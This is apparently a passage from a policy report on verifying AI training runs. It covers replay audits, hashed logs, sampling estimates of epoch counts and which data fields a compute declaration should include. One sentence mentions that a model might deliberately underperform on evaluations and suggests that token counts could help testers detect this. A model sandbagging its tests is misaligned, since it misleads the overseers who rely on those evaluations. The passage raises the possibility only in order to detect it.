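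Replaying a segment shows that the recorded data leads to the recorded checkpoint, but it does not rule out a second, false transcript that leads to the same model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore also requires uniqueness, meaning that nobody could feasibly produce the transcript except by doing the declared work.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to make a second transcript much harder to construct. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a short random number and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes the whole order, so the developer cannot adjust the data afterwards to fit the finished model. The developer also commits to a list of documents before training,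 and an inspector can count the distinct entries. The method works with several epochs if the developer saves at least two checkpoints in each.

Choi and colleagues also found a test of whether the model trained on the listed text. Just after a model trains on a document, its loss on that document drops relative to its loss on held-out text, and the difference then fades. An inspector can look for this drop at each checkpoint. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, the test consistently distinguished segments that used all the claimed data from segments in which the developer had skipped some of it, even when only 5% was missing. The test needed 1% of the documents and about 1.3% as much compute as the training run, not counting any replays. The drop was also visible in a run with two epochs.

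These results suggest that a crude lie about repetition would be easy to catch. If a developer trained four times on 10 trillion tokens and claimed 40 trillion different ones, the model would not have been trained on three quarters of the claimed text, far more than the 5% in the experiment. The test cannot find text that the developer left off the list, because the inspector does not know what to look for. Replays can reveal such text, but Choi and colleagues say that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

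### How far replay has come

Replays are usually inexact. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. An inspector therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a developer could hide small false claims within that tolerance.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed these differences by fixing the order of every operation. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps are public. Anyone can replay any of the 80,957 training steps on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the published result. One person could not feasibly replay the whole run, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps.

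The data order in OPEN-1B depends only on the seed and the lists of files, and the saved state includes an epoch counter for each source. An outsider can therefore work out, without repeating any training, how often each document appears in this order, and can use replays to confirm that the training followed it. The run covered 0.89 epochs of each source and used no document twice. But Donaghy and colleagues did not remove near-copies shared by their two collections of web pages. An outsider can therefore use their record to prove the exact epoch count but not to settle the number of unique tokens, which depends on the deduplication rule.

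Inspectors of a larger run would replay only a random sample of steps. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the chance of catching a false record this way. If k of N steps are false and the inspector replays s of them, the chance of picking at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s)/C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and ten replays, the chance is 5% for one false step and 41% for ten. A developer who presented four epochs as one would have to falsify about 150 of the 200, and ten replays would miss all of them less than once in a million attempts. Random replay is therefore much better suited to checking repetition than to finding a few forbidden documents.

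Xia and colleagues tested their system on LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. They reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In a separate 100-step run, they planted a false report of the size of one update, and a random audit of ten steps found it. Making the training exactly repeatable and recording it slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the text. Passing such an audit shows only that the replayed steps match the sealed record. The prototype also does not prove that each batch came from the declared data set, and an inspector would need that proof to check a count of unique tokens.

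### Proofs that keep the data secret

A rival state may refuse to put its data on any shared cluster. In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this problem by letting a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closest to a way of counting repeats without revealing the data. The developer commits to a hash of every training example and draws each batch with a public random seed. A verifier can then work out which numbered examples training used, and how often, without reading them. Two numbers could still refer to the same text unless the developer also proves that the examples differ. This method, too, covers only fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters. *ZKPROV* (2025) addresses the related problem of proving which data set a developer used without disclosing its contents.

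Computing time is the main obstacle to proving a full training run. *zkDL* (2023) reports proofs in under a second per training step, but for a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites another system that needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. Even at that speed, proving OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps one after another would take 2.3 years, and each step of a language model that size would take far longer to prove.

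Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove the finished model's loss on a text instead. The developer first commits to the model, and the auditor then chooses the text. The computation this takes does not depend on how long training lasted. Generating proofs for the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

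This proof could make the number of unique tokens less important, because an outsider who knows the true loss has less need for an epoch count. It doesn't show how many unique tokens the developer used. The developer could also commit to a weaker model than the one it uses, so inspectors would need to link the proof to the declared training run.

### Counting repeats in a sample

Suppose the inspector has a sealed log with one entry for each time the model trained on a document. If the model saw 40 trillion tokens, at 1,000 tokens per document, the log has T = 40 billion entries. If the entries are plain hashes of the documents, a program can count the distinct ones, since 40 billion hashes of 32 bytes each take up only 1.3 terabytes.

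A developer may object to plain hashes, because anyone with a copy of a book could hash it and check whether it was in the training data. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, but identical documents then get different hashes, so the inspector has to ask the developer to open some entries to look for duplicates. Opening all 40 billion would disclose the whole data set.

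A random sample is enough to estimate the number of epochs. A sample of n entries contains about n²/2 pairs. If the model saw every document R times, each entry has R − 1 other entries with the same document, so the chance that a given pair matches is about (R − 1)/T. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore

n²(R − 1)/(2T)

For a sample of 1 million entries, this is 12.5 × (R − 1). The last column of the table gives the range that would contain the estimate of R in about 95% of samples.

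| Epochs | Expected matching pairs | Estimated epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 3.0 to 5.0 |
| 16 | 187.5 | 13.9 to 18.1 |
| 40 | 487.5 | 36.5 to 43.5 |

The inspector has to open only one entry in 40,000. A much smaller sample would contain too few matches, because the number of matches is proportional to the square of the sample size. A sample of 100,000 entries would produce only about two matches, even with sixteen epochs. The inspector must also draw the sample after the developer has sealed the log, or the developer could remove the repeats from the entries it expects the inspector to open.

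The estimate is harder to make when only some documents are repeated. If half of the entries come from documents that the model saw eight times and the rest from documents it saw once, the sample should contain about 44 matches. Training for 4.5 epochs on the whole dataset would give the same number, but here the ratio of tokens seen to unique tokens is only 1.8. Because the check gives extra weight to heavily repeated documents, it is good at revealing concentrated repetition, but the inspector needs separate figures for each source to turn the matches into a count of unique tokens.

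An inspector who compares only exact text will miss near-copies. A developer could add a different date or serial number to each copy of a document before training. The log would still be true and every replay would succeed, but the inspector would find no matches among a million entries. A near-duplicate search on the opened text could find these copies, though probably not thorough paraphrases.

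Even an accurate log may not show repeats if its entries are not whole documents. Developers commonly join documents and cut the text into pieces of equal length, as Donaghy and colleagues did with pieces of 4,097 tokens. After the documents are reshuffled, the same document falls at a different place in a different piece, so hashes of the pieces do not match.

The calculation fails if the log is false. The developer could replace repeated entries with documents that the model never saw, and the sample would then look like a single epoch. An outsider therefore has to both sample the log and replay training steps, using the same sealed record for both.

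### Evidence from the model itself

An outsider without a log might look for signs of repetition in the finished model. A model is more likely to reproduce a passage if it has trained on it many times. Testing for this can reveal heavy repetition of particular texts, such as a well-known book, but gives little evidence about the average over trillions of tokens. The passage may also have been on hundreds of websites, in which case the model could have trained on it many times in one epoch.

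A broader measure is the gap between a model's loss on unseen text and its loss on its training text. In Chai and Xiong's experiments with models of 14 to 59 million parameters, the gap widened as the number of epochs rose, and it began to widen before the loss on unseen text started to rise. This makes it a useful early warning for a developer who knows the rest of the training set-up.

An outsider would struggle to estimate the number of epochs from the gap. It widened faster in larger models, and faster on code than on more varied text. It also depends on the order of the data. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeating each block of text several times in a row nearly closed the gap, even though held-out loss rose. A small gap is therefore poor evidence that a developer trained with little repetition.

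A developer is unlikely to choose that order just to deceive inspectors, because it makes the model worse. A simpler way to manipulate the gap is to label unused documents as training text, which will make the gap look close to zero. The outsider needs samples of text that the model has and has not seen, and usually only the developer can say which is which.

The memorisation test by Choi and colleagues is stronger because it compares neighbouring checkpoints instead of examining only the final model. It checks whether the model suddenly improves on particular documents when the developer claims to have used them. However, Choi and colleagues found that this effect weakens towards the end of training, as the learning rate falls, and they warn that the test may need changes for models trained for many epochs.

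### Which way would a developer lie?

If the compute total is known, overstating the number of unique tokens makes a model look better trained. A company might do this to impress customers or investors, and a state might do it to deter a rival. Overstating the number could also hide how much of the compute went into repeated tokens that improved the model little.

Understating the number of unique tokens makes a model look weaker. If a state trained only on fresh text but claimed 40 epochs, a rival that applied the standard discount for repetition would underrate the model. A company might understate the number to hide some of its training data. Choi and colleagues list several motives for hiding data, including the use of copyrighted work and the wish to avoid scrutiny of a particular ability. The company could leave the documents it wanted to hide off the list and declare extra passes over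 the rest, which would keep the number of tokens seen consistent with the compute.

Existing compute thresholds count repeated tokens in full, so they give developers little reason to overstate or understate the number of unique tokens. If a regulator or treaty subtracted repeats from the total, developers just above a limit would gain by exaggerating how much data they repeated.

The sampling check protects better against hiding repetition than against exaggerating it. To hide repetition, a developer has to fill the log with other text or alter each copy, but to exaggerate it, the developer only has to list the same documents many times. The sample would then contain the expected number of matches and seem to confirm the false claim. Only a replay, or a test of whether the model learned from those documents at the stated time, would reveal that the developer had trained on other text in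 place of the listed repeats.

A developer may not need to lie about its count, because a looser or stricter deduplication rule can change it several-fold. Inspectors do not need to be certain of catching every outright lie. Shavit assumes that a developer would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply, and suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret. The developer would then have to seal its record before knowing how anyone would check it.

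## Which data fields should a compute declaration contain?

The table compares four possible compute declarations. Each contains all the fields of the one above it.

| Declaration | Fields added | What a reader can work out | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | FLOP | Whether the run is above a threshold | Only the compute estimate itself |
| Totals | Parameters, tokens seen, unique tokens | Average epochs and unique tokens per parameter | Counting distinct text and revealing the size of the model and its data set |
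| Repeat table | Tokens grouped by how many times the model saw them | How much of the training used heavily repeated text | Tracking repeats and revealing how strongly it favours some text |
| Full record | Deduplication rule, its scope, share of synthetic text | Whether two developers' counts are comparable, and how much of the text people wrote | Describing part of its data processing |

In a variant of the invented 400-billion-parameter example, the developer repeats only selected text. Training still takes 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and covers 40 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The model trains on 30 trillion tokens once, 2 trillion four times and 0.1 trillion twenty times.

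### Compute alone and the totals

Heim and Koessler note that a reader who knows only the training compute can infer the model size and the amount of data only by assuming that the developer chose the best split of compute between them. At 20 tokens per parameter, 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 890 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. The model in the example has less than half as many parameters and was trained on more than twice as many tokens.

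A developer who calculates compute as 6ND already knows the parameter count and the number of tokens seen, so the only new figure to declare is the number of unique tokens. Erben and colleagues list the documents that providers should keep for regulators, which cover hardware, utilisation, training time and parameter counts, but not unique tokens.

In the example, the unique tokens add up to 30 + 2 + 0.1 = 32.1 trillion, so the average is 40/32.1 = 1.25 epochs. The model has 80 unique tokens per parameter. A reader with these totals could rule out that the model was trained for 40 epochs on one trillion tokens, and would probably conclude that repetition had little effect.

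### Why an average epoch count is not enough

Very different runs can have the same totals. In all three runs below, the model saw 40 trillion tokens, of which 32.1 trillion were unique, for an average of 1.25 epochs. The last column shows the share of training tokens that came from each repeated group, multiplied by the number of times the model saw that group.

| Seen once | Repeated text | Share × times seen |
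|---|---|---|
| 24.2 trillion | 7.9 trillion seen twice | 0.8 |
| 30 trillion | 2 trillion seen four times, 0.1 trillion seen twenty times | 0.8 and 1.0 |
| 32 trillion | 0.1 trillion seen eighty times | 16 |

This product roughly indicates how much repetition harms a model. In Chai and Xiong's mixtures of fresh and repeated text, the product was between 1.65 and 4.07 when repetition had raised the loss by 0.01 bits per byte. It also predicted small increases in loss much better than the number of repeats alone did.

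By this measure, repeating 7.9 trillion tokens once more is harmless. The example run is probably fine too, because if its two groups cause harm independently, their total of 1.8 is near the bottom of the range. The run that used 0.1 trillion tokens eighty times is far above that range. These predictions are rough, because the models were small and were trained on the repeated text at most 32 times, but the average epoch count would not distinguish the runs at all.

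Runs that repeat part of their data very different numbers of times can have almost the same average number of epochs. In the experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues, the average was 1.10 when the model saw the repeated pool ten times, 1.11 at 155 times, where the largest model did worst, and still 1.11 at 3,000 times. The share of tokens from the pool would not have distinguished these runs either, since it was 10% in all of them.

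### A completed declaration

The full record for the example run might look like this. The last three entries are invented, like the run itself.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, pretraining only |
| Parameters | 400 billion, all active for every token |
| Tokens seen | 40 trillion |
| Unique tokens | 32.1 trillion |
| Seen once | 30 trillion unique, 30 trillion seen (75% of training) |
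| Seen four times | 2 trillion unique, 8 trillion seen (20%) |
| Seen twenty times | 0.1 trillion unique, 2 trillion seen (5%) |
| Deduplication rule | MinHash on five-word runs, 75% similarity |
| Scope of deduplication | All sources and crawls together, before the developer added repeats |
| Synthetic text | 4 trillion unique tokens, each seen once (10% of training) |

The scope of deduplication can matter more than any other entry about the data. Suppose the developer had removed duplicates only within each web crawl, and the 30 trillion tokens "seen once" overlapped as much as those in FineWeb did. Removing duplicates across all crawls would reduce them to about 6 trillion. The run would have 8.1 trillion unique tokens instead of 32.1 trillion, and an average of about five epochs instead of 1.25. Without the scope, a reader could not tell which kind of count the developer had made.

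Without the words "before the developer added repeats", a developer could count extra copies in the training file as unique text.

Synthetic text needs its own entry because it changes how often the model sees human-written text. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws*, a paper on training with rewritten documents, the rewrites are never repeated, so the number of passes over the natural text is

natural epochs = (1 − s) · D/U_n

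where s is the synthetic share of the tokens seen and U_n is the number of unique natural tokens. With 10 trillion natural tokens and 40 trillion tokens seen, a developer who used no synthetic text would make four passes. If half the tokens seen were rewrites, the developer would make only two. The second run would have 30 trillion unique tokens, counting the rewrites, and its overall average of 1.33 epochs would hide the two passes over the natural text.

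*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) tested whether a scaling law for mixtures of natural and synthetic text needs a penalty for repeating the natural text. Without the penalty, the typical error was 1.8 to 3.4 times as large. A reader would need both the synthetic share and the repeat counts for natural text to apply such a law.

The synthetic share is also the hardest entry to check. Erben and colleagues point out that it is difficult to tell whether a data set contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. They also want compute rules to treat a company that generates synthetic data the same as one that buys it. Counting the synthetic tokens, rather than the compute used to generate them, achieves this automatically.

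### Does a first filter need this detail?

The most basic objection to adding fields comes from Heim and Koessler's view of compute as a first filter. A filter has to be cheap, hard to evade and available before training starts. They rate compute highly on all three, and rate the amount and quality of training data lower on ease of measurement. They also advise regulators against using effective compute, because researchers have not agreed how to measure it and outsiders would need proprietary information to verify it.

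This is a good argument for keeping the threshold in plain FLOP. Subtracting repeated tokens would require a discount, and there isn't enough evidence to set one. But the declaration can include the extra fields alongside the total. The developer would report token counts without estimating what the repeats were worth, and readers could apply whichever scaling law they trusted. A developer could declare its planned compute before training and file the data fields when the run ends.

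The objection is also weaker for a treaty partner, which may have to judge the model from the declaration alone.

Where thorough testing is possible, it gives better evidence of a model's ability than a prediction from token counts. However, Heim and Koessler list several weaknesses of evaluations. Testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, small changes to a prompt can change the results, and a developer or the model itself may deliberately underperform. Token counts could help testers detect deliberate underperformance. If a model does much worse than its compute suggests, heavy repetition of training data is one innocent explanation, and a declaration that rules it out gives testers a reason to look harder.

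### Light repetition and larger gaps

Most of the repetition that developers have reported is light, which has little effect on effective compute. Chai and Xiong found that tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones for every model size and training length they tested. Under the effective-data law, four epochs lower the invented model's effective compute by only about 7%. The usual compute formula, 6ND, is no more exact than that. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from 6ND and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

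A reader can ignore repetition only after learning that it was light. A unique token count is mainly useful for ruling out repetition heavy enough to make a compute figure misleading.

Other omissions from compute figures may cause larger errors. In a 2025 essay, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. They estimate that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer when answering, and a training total does not include the compute used for that.

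The essay also describes other gaps. In distillation, the teacher's training compute may not appear in the student's total. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining. The rules the essay examines leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

These examples are a strong reason to ask for compute by training stage, which would probably be the better choice if a form had room for only one more field. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. But according to the essay, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

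But a developer can report both kinds of field, and they are more useful together. The example declaration covers only pretraining because repetition has different effects in pretraining and fine-tuning, so a repeat table that combined the two stages would be hard to interpret.

### Trade secrets

Developers may regard all these figures as commercially sensitive. Erben and colleagues expect developers to be more protective of a model's architecture and the size of its data set than of how heavily they used their chips. The developer xAI has sued California's attorney general over AB 2013, the state's training data law. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argues that its training data sets and the ways it uses them are trade secrets, and that the law would destroy their value.

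The courts have not yet settled the question. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). On 18 November, xAI asked an appeals court to reverse the decision, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

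The case concerns high-level summaries, so even a final victory for California would not show that a state could demand a repeat table. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that specific instructions are easier to defend as trade secrets than general facts, because a competitor can copy them. By that reasoning, a total of 32.1 trillion unique tokens reveals little, while exact deduplication settings or repeat counts for each named source are closer to instructions a competitor could copy. The repeat table falls in between, because it reveals that the developer thought 0.1 trillion tokens were worth using twenty times, but not which ones.

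Hattingh also suggests that disclosure to regulators could meet some of the public interest in training data. A developer could publish the totals and give the regulator the rest. This does not help when the reader is a rival state. In that case, the developer could group the repeat counts into bands, such as two to four times and more than sixteen times, but each band should still list both unique tokens and tokens seen. If the example declaration gave only unique tokens for these two bands, the most repeated text could have been used anywhere from 20 to 60 times.

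### Asking for detail only when repetition is heavy

A rule could require the repeat table only for runs above a certain average epoch count or below a certain number of unique tokens per parameter, which could exempt most developers. The accompanying table shows how limits of four epochs and ten unique tokens per parameter would apply to five runs.

| Run | Average epochs | Unique tokens per parameter | Above four epochs? | Below ten tokens per parameter? |
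|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 164 | 23 | Yes | No |
| Galactica | 4.25 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Example run | 1.25 | 80 | No | No |
| 0.1 trillion tokens seen eighty times | 1.25 | 80 | No | No |
| Worst 344-million-parameter run by Chudnovsky and colleagues | 1.11 | 18 | No | No |

The limit on unique tokens per parameter works badly by itself. It misses Model G, which trained for 164 epochs but has plenty of unique text for its small size. It would also flag a large model trained once on a small amount of unique text, even though that model has no repeats to report. The epoch limit flags both Model G and Galactica, but neither limit flags the runs that concentrated their repeats in a small part of the data.

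Combining the two limits does not solve this, because the calculation of z, a variable in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty, still starts from the average. As a result, z is about 7 for Model G but only 0.003 for the run with text seen eighty times.

No fixed limit can mark the point at which repetition becomes harmful, because that point depends on the training method and on how many tokens the model is trained on per parameter. A limit of four epochs is cautious for many runs. That is acceptable if developers who exceed it only have to fill in a table, but it would be unfair to use the limit to impose fines or discount the compute total.

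A better rule would be based on the most repeated text instead of the average. For example, a developer could be required to file the repeat table if more than 1% of the tokens seen came from text seen more than four times. This rule would cover all five runs in the table, but not a run with exactly four passes over everything. The 1% figure is a cautious guess, since Chudnovsky and colleagues tested only a share of 10%.

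The rule would reduce disclosure but not work, because a developer has to count its repeats to know whether it applies. Three further conditions would make it harder to avoid:

- Every developer would still report the totals, because four epochs can do noticeable harm when a model has little text for its size.
- Every developer would also report the deduplication rule, its scope and the synthetic share. Otherwise, a developer could stay below the limit by counting near-copies or paraphrases as new text.
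- A developer below the limit would have to state this explicitly, since a blank field could also mean that nobody had counted.

Under this rule, the developer of the example run would have to file the repeat table because 5% of the training tokens came from text seen twenty times. A developer that trained once on 40 trillion different tokens would not need to file it.
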